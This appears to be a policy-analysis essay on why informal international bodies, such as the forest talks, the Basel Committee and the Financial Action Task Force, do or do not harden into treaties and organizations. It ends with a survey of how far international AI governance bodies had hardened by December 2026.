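| Sovereignty | Forest countries refuse generous payments that depend on measured results | Brazil accepted such payments in 2008, but kept control of the money |
| Timber interests | Countries' positions follow what a treaty would do to their exports | Fits Malaysia and Canada; untested for most others |
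| No cross-border harm | Support for a treaty rises as evidence of harm abroad improves | Governments mostly took the new evidence to the climate talks |
| No money | Opponents change sides after a firm offer of money for a treaty | Nobody has made a large enough offer |
| No sponsor | A rich state spends heavily to win a treaty, and succeeds | No state has tried |
| Built to be empty | Private records show opponents proposing the Forum in order to end treaty talks | Dimitrov infers the purpose largely from the Forum's lack of powers |

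Lack of money and lack of a sponsor are hard to separate as explanations because a committed sponsor would presumably have paid. If a state had offered a lot of money and still failed, that would be good evidence for the sovereignty explanation.

### Labels, import bans and payments

After Rio, environmental groups turned to consumers. In 1993 they joined with timber businesses and others to found the Forest Stewardship Council, which labels wood from well-managed forests, and industry groups later set up rival labels. Cashore and Nathan's *Lessons for Capacity Building from Governing Through Global Supply Chains* describes a large literature on whether such private schemes can fill gaps left by weak states. They have done so only slightly for tropical forests. Most certified forest is in Europe and North America, and a label on wood does little to stop a farmer from clearing land for cattle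 or soy.

*How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World* (Zantow, 2026) identifies agriculture as a major driver of tropical forest loss and the EU as a major source of demand for the products. A 2023 EU regulation bans the sale of beef, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood from land deforested after 2020, even if the clearing was legal in the producing country. The ban applies the same kind of market-access pressure that spread the Basel standards, but no international body agreed on the rule first.

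The ban was supposed to start at the end of 2024. After complaints from producing countries, European companies and some EU governments, the EU postponed it twice, by a year each time. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) gives the current start date as December 30, 2026. The Commission was still adjusting the list of products in July, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). In September, Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) reported that a webinar for Australian exporters seemed to have removed any doubt that the rules would go ahead. Their effect is still unknown, and exporters may simply send their deforestation-free goods to Europe and the rest elsewhere.

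At the climate talks in 2005, Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica, which had both wanted a forest convention in 1997, proposed that rich countries pay developing ones for reducing deforestation. In 2008 Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by about 80% between 2004 and 2012, but more than half of the drop came before Norway had paid anything, so the decline was mainly due to Brazil's own policing and satellite monitoring.

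These substitutes may have weakened the later attempts at a treaty, because a timber company that wanted a common definition of good forestry could get a label instead, and a government that wanted money for its forests could ask for it in the climate talks. They probably did not cause the early failures, since governments had already rejected a treaty in 1992, before most of the substitutes existed.

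### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 imposed a binding duty, which international forest policy lacked. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the roughly 200-page draft and said no rewording could make it acceptable. American officials argued that inspections would expose defense work and drug companies' secrets without catching violators. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. The talks ended, and members settled for regular meetings and,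 from 2006, a support unit of three people.

Satellites can show where forest has been cleared, so monitoring was never the main obstacle to a forest treaty. Biological weapons are harder to monitor, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and an inspector who finds nothing suspicious has not proved much. Their case shows that hardening can stall over monitoring even when governments agree on the goal and have accepted a legal duty.

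### The OECD's investment agreement

From 1995 to 1998, OECD members negotiated a Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which would have let foreign investors take governments to binding arbitration. The talks overlapped with the OECD's talks on bribery, which involved largely the same governments. The investment talks had a capable secretariat, an exclusive membership and, at first, the support of big business.

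Campaigners obtained a draft of the OECD's Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1997 and published it online. Hundreds of groups objected that companies could use the agreement to challenge environmental and labor laws, and France and Canada worried about their film industries. Governments had meanwhile asked for so many exceptions that businesses began to lose interest. France withdrew in October 1998, and the talks ended that December.

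Publicity had helped the bribery convention because no minister wanted to defend bribes in public, but it hurt the investment agreement because ministers could easily defend film subsidies and environmental laws. Investors also had a much better substitute than forest campaigners did, since well over 1,500 bilateral investment treaties already existed and many provided for binding arbitration.

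## How often informal bodies harden

The GATT, the Financial Stability Forum, the Basel Committee, the IPCC and the OECD's bribery group are well known mainly because they became important. Few people write histories of ministers' meetings that lapsed after a few communiqués. Readers can learn from the famous cases how a body hardens, but almost nothing about how likely a new one is to do so.

### What a list of successes leaves out

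In a hypothetical set of 40 informal bodies, 5 hardened, and governments had founded all 5 in response to a crisis. A researcher who studies only those 5 will probably conclude that a crisis is the main reason bodies harden, but one who studies all 40 will get a different impression.

| | Founded after a crisis | Founded in calmer times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stayed informal or ended | 28 | 7 | 35 |
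| Total | 33 | 7 | 40 |

Most of the failures also began after a crisis. Of the 33 bodies that did, 15% hardened, barely more than the 12.5% for the whole set of 40. None of the seven founded in calmer times hardened, but seven is a small number. Even if crises made no difference, there would be a 36% chance that all five bodies that hardened had begun after one.

Political scientists call this selection bias. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), an essay on the life spans of international organizations, cites Barbara Geddes's 1990 article on the problem, "How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get". Studying known failures such as the forest talks helps to test explanations, but it doesn't show how often informal bodies harden, because remembered failures are also an unusual group.

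### Counting what happened to them

Vabulas and Snidal have come closest to a full count of these bodies. They started from a yearbook of international organizations, checked it against other lists and asked experts. They identified 149 bodies, founded since 1815, that began with neither a treaty nor a secretariat, and recorded what had become of each by 2017.

| Outcome by 2017 | Bodies | Share |
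|---|---|---|
| Still no treaty or secretariat | 94 | 63% |
| Gained a secretariat only | 21 | 14% |
| Gained a treaty only | 4 | 3% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
| Ended without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

About a quarter of the bodies had gained a treaty, a secretariat or both, and a tenth had gained a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organization that turned back into an informal one.

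These shares probably understate how many of the bodies will eventually formalize, because many are still young. The 94 that remained informal were 19 years old on average, while the 11 that gained both features took an average of over 20 years. The Inter-American System skews that second average because it took 122 years to become the Organization of American States. If the 11 bodies averaged 20 years, the other ten averaged only about 10.

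A yearly rate partly solves this problem. The 94 surviving informal bodies had existed for a combined total of about 1,800 years. If the other 55 each spent 10 to 20 years as informal bodies before they formalized or ended, the total is between 2,300 and 2,900 years. In that time 36 bodies gained a treaty or a secretariat, or about 1.2% to 1.5% a year. At a constant rate, 22% to 27% of new bodies would gain one or the other within 20 years, and 10% to 12% would gain a treaty. This is a rough estimate, because the 10 to 20 years is a guess and the rate has surely changed since 1815.

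It also applies to only one kind of body, since Vabulas and Snidal exclude networks of regulators and groups inside a formal organization. Probably none of the five famous bodies would have met their criteria when it began. The GATT was a binding agreement, the Financial Stability Forum and the IPCC had secretariats, the Basel Committee consisted of supervisors, and the bribery group belonged to the OECD. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group do qualify.

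Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that small, poor or short-lived bodies leave few traces, so their data probably omit many that ended early and therefore overstate the rate of formalization. But the data also miss hardening that doesn't involve a treaty or a secretariat. A body that introduced peer review, or whose members began to follow its standards, would still appear unchanged.

Roger and Rowan use a broader definition that depends only on whether the founding text is legally binding. Their *Analyzing International Organizations* (2020) counts 217 informal organizations between 1815 and 2010. It also reports that the most widely used list of formal organizations mistakenly includes as many as 30 informal ones, among them the GATT, whose members never managed to establish it as an organization by treaty. Their *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (2022) estimates that informal bodies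 make up a third of international organizations now operating.

Under this definition, a body can have a large staff and still be informal. The 21 bodies that gained only a secretariat would still count as informal, so the share of Vabulas and Snidal's bodies that became formal would fall from 24% to 10%. Roger and Rowan built their own dataset of which states belonged to which bodies in each year, but it does not give a rate of hardening. No reliable rate exists for informal bodies as a whole.

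### More informal bodies, fewer new formal ones

Governments have created informal bodies much faster since the 1970s. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, counts 14 in 1960, 31 in 1975 and 179 in 2005. There were already about 185 formal organizations in 1960, and their number began to level off in the second half of the 1970s. Vabulas and Snidal date this plateau to the 1990s.

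No wave of new formal organizations had followed the informal ones by 2005. If informal bodies usually became formal, one should have appeared after a decade or two. The absence of a wave is fairly weak evidence, because many of the informal bodies were still young in 2005, and the closure of other formal organizations could have offset some conversions in the total. But it fits the low rate in Vabulas and Snidal's data.

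Many governments may also have lasting reasons to stay informal. Roger argues that independent officials in powerful states prefer informal bodies because these let them keep more control over their dealings abroad, and that politicians use such bodies to get around opponents at home. He points out that regional bodies dealing with the same problem, such as money laundering, often differ in how formal they are. If the problem determined the form, they should be more alike.

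### Why celebrated networks became more like organizations

*Back to Basics*, by Daugirdas and Linos, reports a much higher figure for a more prominent group of 19 networks, which the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter had praised in a 2004 book. By 2022, 15 of them had admitted more countries. Of the 16 with public information about their staff, 12 had set up or enlarged a secretariat.

Daugirdas and Linos reasonably consider these networks a hard test, since people admired them for being small and informal, but some already resembled formal organizations. When the book came out, Interpol had 181 member countries and a headquarters in Lyon with extensive legal immunities. Any growth in staff, however small, also counted. The three networks without public information are probably among the less formal ones, and if none had gained staff, the share would fall from 75% to 63%.

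The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, became much stronger without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 for only five years. It now has an open-ended mandate and a secretariat of 65 people, and 205 jurisdictions take part in its work in some form, though not all have equal voting rights. Its members expanded it partly because they needed support from countries outside the original group. Russia was on the task force's blacklist in 2002 and became a full member in 2003. In 2005 it backed a UN Security Council resolution that urged every state to follow the task force's recommendations.

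Around 2017, European members wanted to turn the task force into a full international organization. American negotiators were reluctant, perhaps because they had almost no chance of getting a treaty through the Senate.

According to Daugirdas and Linos, the standard form of an international organization is attractive because other governments and organizations already know how to deal with it. An international organization can sign binding agreements, while a network can usually sign only memoranda. Many countries have laws that protect an organization's staff from lawsuits over their official work and exempt their salaries from tax. An organization can also become an observer at the UN and elsewhere more easily than a network can.

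An informal network has to arrange things like work permits and legal immunities one at a time, or do without them. The Global Counterterrorism Forum advertised a job that was open only to people who could already live and work in the Netherlands. The Egmont Group, which connects national units that investigate suspicious payments, opened a permanent secretariat in Toronto and obtained immunities from the Canadian government. The group has grown from 24 member countries to 167.

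The evidence for these reasons is weaker than the evidence for the trend. Much of it comes from a dozen interviews with current and former officials, some of whom had something to gain. A lawyer at one institution said she could always get her colleagues' attention by mentioning that formal status might make their salaries tax-free. The benefits are also mostly administrative, so they give a network good reasons to hire staff and seek legal status but give governments little reason to accept binding rules.

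The G7 and the G20 barely changed. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Hagebölling, 2024) explains how the G20 manages without a secretariat. The past, present and next chairs share the work. Leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, prepare the summits, and officials use information technology to stay in touch. An organization with a lot of work can therefore remain informal for a long time, at least if its members are rich enough to lend it their own staff.

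### Organizations that exist but do little

An organization can have a treaty and a secretariat and still achieve nothing. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) used data from 1948 to 2013 to examine 70 organizations that governments had set up to promote free trade among their members. All of them had a secretariat or headquarters.

Gray first estimated how much each group of countries should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Gray counted an organization as dead in a given year if the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. If it still operated but its members traded less than predicted, it was a "zombie". Otherwise it was alive. By this measure, about 52% of the organizations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

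The most widely used data set of international organizations records the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African countries, as existing without interruption, although it has not always been active. It went dormant four months after its founding because of an uprising in Algeria. It later held meetings until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

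Gray's measure is crude in other ways. Countries may trade little because of a war that no trade secretariat could have prevented, or trade a lot because of some other agreement. An organization may also succeed at something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade but became an important peacekeeper after it intervened in Liberia's civil war in 1990. Even if a third of the zombies are mislabeled, about a third of these formal organizations were dead or achieving little.

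Gray attributes much of the difference to whether a secretariat can attract good staff and act without constant political approval. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively well off. As Guyana became poorer and the city more dangerous, the secretariat had trouble filling its senior posts. A body that hardens by hiring permanent staff can therefore weaken again later. *Discovering Cooperation* also notes that the authority states delegate to international organizations grows in some cases but stays the same or declines in others.

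However, a quiet period does not always mean failure. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that an organization that keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory until political conditions change. The GATT received only seven complaints in the 1960s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did almost nothing for 13 years before it tightened its rules in 1992. Anyone who judged either body during its slump would have been too pessimistic.

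Formal organizations also close fairly often. Vabulas and Snidal cite a count in which 178 of 528 formal organizations created since 1815, or 34%, had ended. In their own data, 13% of informal bodies had ended, or 18% if a body is counted as ended after five years without activity instead of ten. This comparison makes it hard to argue that a body must formalize to survive, but it does not show that informal bodies are safer, because they are younger and have had less time to fail.

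### What to expect of a new body

As a starting estimate, a new group of ministers with no treaty or secretariat has about a 25% chance of gaining at least one of these within 20 years, and about a 10% chance of gaining a treaty. It will most likely still be meeting in much the same form. The 25% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 40%, because the yearly rate is partly guesswork and some bodies are missing from the data.

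A prominent network of regulators with a budget and a host has better odds of growing. Daugirdas and Linos's results suggest it is more likely than not to admit new members and add staff over two decades. They give no reason to expect a treaty, and the American position on the Financial Action Task Force casts some doubt on that prospect.

If bodies that formalize did only as well as Gray's trade organizations, about half of them would be doing their job in any given year. A new body's chance of formalizing is one in four, so its chance of formalizing and also doing its job would be roughly one in eight. This estimate leaves out bodies like the Basel Committee, whose standards gained force through national law while its own legal status stayed the same. Nobody has counted how many others took that route, or how many tried and failed, so the odds of hardening in practice could be well above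 or below one in eight.

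## Which causes the cases share

On average, an informal body has a one-in-four chance of gaining a treaty or a secretariat, but these bodies differ widely, so governments that want a new one to harden need to know what might improve its odds. The usual explanations for hardening are a powerful sponsor, a crisis, and a capable secretariat or group of experts. Two less familiar causes, a disadvantage for states outside the body and national officials who can apply its rules, fit the cases at least as well.

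### Seven cases side by side

The years in the table count from the start of each body or set of talks, and the ratings of the gains are rough judgments.

| Case | Starting form | Years to main steps | Sponsor | Crisis | Staff and experts | Gain in form | Gain in effect | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT and WTO | Provisional treaty, no organization (1948) | 31 to a written dispute procedure, 47 to the WTO | US and European Community | None | Panels and secretariat developed the procedure | Large | Moderate | No working appeals body since 2019 |
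| Financial Stability Board | Discussion group (1999) | 10 to a charter, 14 to Swiss legal status | G7, then G20 | Financial crisis of 2008 | Standards and assessments already existed | Small | Large for big banks, uneven elsewhere | Delayed reforms |
| Basel Committee | Committee of supervisors (1975) | 13 to a capital rule, 37 to grades | US and Britain | Debt crisis of the 1980s, then 2008 | Members were the experts | Almost none | Large | Late and weakened rules |
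| IPCC | Panel without a treaty (1988) | 5 to common review rules, 23 to an executive committee | US, at the founding | None at the founding | UN officials sought action, scientists wrote the reports | Small | Large for emissions accounting, small for emissions | US withdrawal, deadlock over dates |
| OECD bribery group | Working group in a treaty organization (1989) | 5 to a recommendation, 8 to a convention, 21 to enforcement reviews | US | Corruption scandals | Staff helped with reviews | Large | Moderate | American pause in 2025 |
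| Export-control clubs | Meetings of suppliers (1975) | 3 to guidelines, 17 to a dual-use list | US and other suppliers | India's nuclear test, Iraq's weapons programs | National officials, almost no staff | Almost none | Large for licensing, unclear for weapons | Russian vetoes |
| Forest talks | G7 call for a treaty (1990) | 10 to a permanent forum, 17 to a non-binding text | None willing to pay | None | FAO favored a treaty | Small | Little visible | Nothing to reverse |

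The bodies often became more formal or more effective, but not both. The Basel Committee changed what banks do almost everywhere without changing its own legal status, while the forest talks produced a permanent UN body that had little effect. Formality and effectiveness may therefore have different causes.

### What seven cases can prove

A cause is necessary if no body hardens without it, and sufficient if every body that has it hardens. One clear exception refutes either claim, so even seven cases can rule out many such claims. A cause is merely helpful if it improves the odds of hardening, and showing that requires comparing many bodies that have it with many that don't.

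Seven cases can confirm very little. Even if all six of the bodies that hardened had a sponsor, sponsors could be much less common among hardened bodies in general. If only 61% of hardened bodies had one, six picked at random would all have one about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). These six are also famous successes rather than a random sample.

The causes are hard to separate as well. Five causes that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and seven cases cover at most seven of them. A rich sponsor usually also has a large market from which it can exclude others, so we cannot tell from these cases how much either would achieve alone. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, expect that several causes usually combine to determine how informal a body is, which would make it a mistake to look for a single decisive cause.

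### Sponsors and their departure

The United States supported all six hardened bodies at some important step, usually together with other rich countries. But smaller groups have made binding agreements without it. Burmester (2019), in *International Organizations as Actors and Arenas in International Politics*, found seven occasions when bodies without a founding treaty or their own staff produced binding law. The Melanesian Spearhead Group, a set of Pacific island states, reached a free trade agreement in 1993. In 2015 the Visegrad Group of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic created a patent institute that offered their inventors lower rates. Some of these agreements set up a separate organization and left the original group informal, so they are only partial examples of hardening. Still, they make it unlikely that a few neighbors need a global power's support to make narrow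 agreements.

A sponsor is not enough either. American governments wanted both the International Trade Organization and the forest convention, but would not accept the political consequences or the expense, and both plans failed.

Powerful states may also prefer weak institutions. Westerwinter and colleagues note that informal bodies constrain such states less than formal ones do. A state that sponsors a body may therefore want other countries to follow rules without wanting a tribunal that could rule against it. The United States, for instance, pushed for binding trade rulings but turned against the Appellate Body after losing some important cases.

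When a sponsor leaves, the damage depends on what it supplied. The WTO lost its appeals body but kept its panels, the IPCC mainly lost money, and a pause in American prosecutions weakened the bribery convention. Rules that other countries had already written into their own laws held up better. For example, the American pause did not affect Britain's Bribery Act.

Other countries can try to fill the gap. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, argues that any new international order will have to come from middle powers, regional institutions, networks of regulators, companies and campaign groups. The interim appeal arrangement at the WTO and the European task force on bribery are early examples. Both are useful, but neither replaces American participation in appeals or the reach that American prosecutors get from the New York stock exchanges.

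### Crises that helped and crises that did not

The Financial Stability Board is the best evidence that crises cause informal bodies to harden. The same governments kept the forum that preceded it for ten years, then changed it within months of the failure of Lehman Brothers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also tightened its rules soon after inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons program.

But many important steps did not follow a crisis. GATT members moved from working parties to panels in the 1950s because panels worked better. Governments founded the IPCC before most voters had heard of global warming. The bribery group's enforcement reviews, which seem to have changed companies' behavior more than the convention itself, began in 2010 as the next phase of a planned program. The collapse of GATT compliance during the 1980s might count as a crisis, but if slow deterioration counts, nearly every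 institution has had a crisis and the claim can't be tested.

Some crises also produced little or nothing. In the autumn of 2001, a few months after the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons, someone mailed anthrax to American senators and news organizations, and five people died. The talks on inspections did not resume. The Asian financial crisis led only to a forum that placed no obligations on its members. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made export controls more urgent, but it set members of the Wassenaar Arrangement against each other.

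A crisis seems to help most when it hurts the governments that would have to act but leaves them on the same side, and when a proposal is ready. All of this was true in 2008. A crisis can also make governments want to act without making them agree on what would work. The anthrax letters hurt the United States, and a draft protocol was ready, but American officials did not believe its inspections would catch anyone.

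The effect of a crisis also wears off, as it did with bank capital rules after 2008. Crises are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a body to harden, and they probably affect when it hardens more than whether it does.

### Whether staff push or prepare

Scholars who study the staff of international organizations think the staff's influence is easy to underestimate. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argue that these organizations often stray from the goals their founders supposedly set. They argue that staff have power because people accept officials who seem to be applying impersonal rules, and because officials control information and expertise that others need. If they are right, a secretariat could push an informal body to become a stronger institution than its members intended.

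The strongest numbers come from *The Making of Global Governance* (Johnson 2014), the opening chapter of a book on how existing organizations create new ones. Johnson drew a random sample of 180 organizations and found that staff of existing organizations had helped design about 65% of them. Before 1945, governments had designed them alone. Staff involvement varied widely. UN agencies largely launched the joint program on AIDS themselves, while OECD staff helped design the International Energy Agency because governments invited them to. The 65% figure therefore shows that staff usually took part, but not how often they changed the result. It also covers only how organizations were created, not how they later grew.

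Staff can make a new body harder for governments to control. Busby (2015), in *Are states losing control to IOs?*, reports Johnson's statistical finding that when staff design an organization with little or no input from governments, the chance that governments meet at least once a year to oversee it falls by 46 percentage points. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) adds that staff gain freedom over the design even when they openly oppose what governments want. Governments may accept this because they need the staff's expertise and have to offer something in return.

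Johnson's main example is the IPCC, which the United States proposed two years after rejecting a similar idea from UNEP's staff. In 2002 President George W. Bush declined to support a second term for the panel's American chair and sent diplomats abroad to campaign for an Indian economist. The economist won, said he was no American "toady" and promptly criticized American environmental policy. Johnson attributes the panel's independence partly to funding from two UN agencies, because it makes an American threat to withhold money less effective.

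The funding figures make this less convincing. Biermann's *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* cites research showing that just 17 countries supply 95% of the panel's income, and that the United States alone supplied 39% until 2017. The strain on the budget since the American withdrawal also suggests that the panel was never well protected from losing money. It was better protected from interference with its findings, because scientists write the chapters.

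The role of UNEP's staff in founding the panel is ambiguous too. They put the question on the agenda, but governments created an assessment panel instead of the convention that UNEP's head had sought.

Andrew Moravcsik is the most thorough critic of claims about staff influence. In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), he points out that most studies pick a successful negotiation with an energetic official and credit the official. He asks whether an interested government could have done the same work. Governments employ millions of people and have long experience of negotiation, so they should need outside help only when useful information or ideas are scarce. He examined five major negotiations in the European Community, whose Commission had about 15,000 staff and unusually strong powers, and found that international officials' efforts were generally late, redundant or futile. They made a distinct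 contribution only to the Single European Act of the 1980s, and even there they made agreement easier without changing who gained from it.

These results fit most of the big bargains in the seven cases. The United States and the European Community closed the Uruguay Round, and G20 leaders upgraded the Financial Stability Forum. But Moravcsik looked only at major treaty negotiations and says his analysis would need changes to explain daily administration. The GATT's staff and panelists shaped its dispute procedure through that daily work. The negotiators he studied also came from rich countries with large ministries. A small government with two diplomats in Geneva may depend on the secretariat for information that France or Germany would collect itself.

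Staff also have less influence when governments have more at stake. *Managers of Global Change*, a 2009 study that Biermann helped lead, found that close scrutiny by governments kept the secretariat of the UN climate convention in a "straitjacket". According to Busby, it had the least freedom of the nine bureaucracies in the study. Biermann now cites later research showing that the secretariat, which has about 500 employees, gained more freedom after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, but "with the permission of governments", which could presumably have refused. Busby argues that when states care enough, they can cut an organization's budget, turn to other organizations or replace its leaders. For instance, audits in 2011 found that recipients had diverted modest sums from the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS and other diseases. American pressure then led the fund's board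 to impose a new general manager on the executive director, who resigned.

A body can harden in effect without a permanent secretariat, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did, and the UN Forum on Forests shows that having one is not enough. A body can also borrow a secretariat from another organization. Roger's *The coral reefs of global governance* examined about 200 informal organizations active in 2010 and found that 51% had help from at least one formal organization, which provided or hosted the secretariat for nearly a quarter of them. Roger argues that this borrowing reduces the pressure to write a treaty. The Financial Stability Board fits this argument well, because the BIS houses its staff.

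Experts mattered more for having options ready than for persuading governments to act. When the European Community needed a proposal for a trade organization, it drew on John Jackson's, and the G20 used financial standards that technical committees had already written. This preparation takes little effort compared with a sponsor's political work, but much of it goes unused, as did the many drafts of a forest convention.

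### Costs outside and officials at home

A sponsor can make a body harder to refuse by leaving non-members worse off. *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations* argues that some governments have far more influence than others on new institutions, among them governments that would mind least if nothing changed and governments that can remove the status quo as an option. The United States and the European Community removed it when they planned to leave the old GATT. American and British regulators did something similar to Japan's banks.

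In Burmester's examples, the incentive is a benefit that members of a small group get and outsiders do not. He argues that informal bodies produce binding law only if three conditions hold: members cannot get what they want elsewhere, the subject is narrow, and members can keep the benefits to themselves. The New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa created in 2014, met all three. Its founders had failed to get more say in the World Bank, they kept the talks separate from those on a currency agreement, and the bank was to lend mainly to them. Burmester derived the conditions from the seven agreements he uses them to explain, so they still need to be tested on other bodies.

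An informal body can become a strong institution without putting outsiders at a disadvantage. A government that ignores the IPCC loses little except its say over the summaries, and companies from countries outside the bribery convention can gain contracts when their competitors stop paying bribes. But where outsiders are at a disadvantage, it probably helps a great deal. Even in the forest talks, Malaysia began to support a treaty when its timber exporters faced boycotts that a treaty might have prevented. The effect is strongest on countries that need access to a market, so their support is weak evidence that they think the rules are fair.

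Rules also take hold more easily when the officials who agree to them can apply them at home. Bank supervisors could mostly do this with capital requirements, and licensing officers could add a machine to a list of controlled goods. But the diplomats who negotiated over forests had no authority over the farmers clearing them.

Officials' ability to apply rules at home is not enough, because they may choose not to act, as when British prosecutors dropped the BAE case. It is not always necessary either, since GATT members often complied with rulings that required changes in legislation. This ability therefore looks most important for bodies like the Basel Committee, which have no legal force of their own.

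### Starting with a small group

Governments can also influence hardening by choosing who joins first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observe that many international organizations begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually want. They argue that starting small can be a sensible way to get deeper cooperation, because the states most committed to a goal can agree on a demanding standard before others join.

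Suppose five countries want to agree on how many safety inspections their chemical plants should have each year. They prefer 10, 8, 6, 5 and 2 inspections, and without an agreement there would be none. Each country judges a result by its distance from the country's preferred number. If all five negotiate together under positive consensus, the least willing country blocks anything above 2, so all five inspect their own plants twice a year.

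Now suppose the two most eager countries start alone. They agree on 8 because the second blocks anything higher. They then offer membership to any of the others that accept the standard.

| Preferred number | Distance from 8, if it joins | Distance from 0, if it stays out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | Joins |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | Joins |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Stays out |

Four countries now inspect each plant eight times a year. Newcomers cannot lower the standard, because the founders can veto a change. The members could also tax chemicals from outside. If the last country dislikes the tax as much as being 5 inspections away from its preferred number, its loss from staying out is 2 + 5 = 7. Its loss from joining is 6, so it joins too. A penalty on outsiders can therefore give a small group both a high standard and full membership.

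One objection is that late joiners may refuse rules they did not write. If resentment at receiving a finished text adds 3 to the loss from joining, the country that prefers 5 inspections loses 6 by joining and 5 by staying out, so it stays out without the tax. The last country to join may also have the most dangerous plants, in which case eight careful inspections in every other country achieve little.

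The cases give mixed evidence on whether starting with few members helps. The GATT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Financial Stability Board all started small and grew. Large developing economies accepted the Board's standards, probably because they got seats in return and took on no legal obligations. China and India have not joined the bribery convention, which would bind them legally. The IPCC was open to every country almost from the start and still gained authority, but it asked members to accept findings rather than take on burdens.

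Expansion under positive consensus carries a risk even when newcomers accept the rules. Each new member gains the veto that protects the founders' standard and can use it to block stricter rules or later applicants. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, 29 years after the group was founded, and blocked India's admission in 2016.

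## How far international AI bodies have hardened by December 2026

Governments have set up international AI bodies much faster than they have given them powers. The European Union has a binding AI law, but it covers only the EU's own market. No wider body can make a company test or withhold a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

The table rates each AI body on the features used for the ferry ministers, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The ratings are rough, and plans that have not been carried out don't count. Low scores now are weak evidence about where these bodies will end up, because most are about three years old or younger, and the Basel Committee took 13 years to agree on a capital rule.

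| Body and starting year | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Staff and budget | Monitoring | Consequences | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Softened by 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | New name, little other change |
| International AI Safety Report, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hardened slightly by 2025 |
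| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hardened in 2025 |
| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Steadier budget, no longer separate |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Hardened |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A treaty from the start |
| China's proposed AI organization, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Still a proposal in June 2026 |

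None of them earns a point for consequences, because ignoring them costs a government or company little beyond some embarrassment.

### The summits and their offshoots

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they promised little more than to keep working together. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies went further by promising to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. Each company chose its own limits, and nobody had the job of checking them.

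The emphasis changed in February 2025, when France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment and adoption. Vice President JD Vance warned there against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain did not sign it either. India called the next meeting, planned for February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The series has no charter or staff, so each host writes the agenda and can change the meetings' purpose.

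Two offshoots of the summits have some staff. Several governments had set up AI safety institutes, public offices that test models, and in November 2024 ten members linked theirs in an international network. The institutes' employees do the network's work. They have tested the same models together to compare methods, but the network does not inspect its members or AI companies.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. By November 2026 the network linking these institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its new name describes technical work and no longer mentions safety. The change might reflect a retreat from safety, or it might have been needed to keep reluctant governments in the network.

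The other offshoot is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. About 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published an interim version in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025, with a secretariat inside the British institute. The report covers research on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. Governments nominated advisers and could comment, but the authors decided the content. They therefore avoided the sentence-by-sentence government approval that slows the IPCC, but no government has formally agreed to the findings.

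### What the OECD took over

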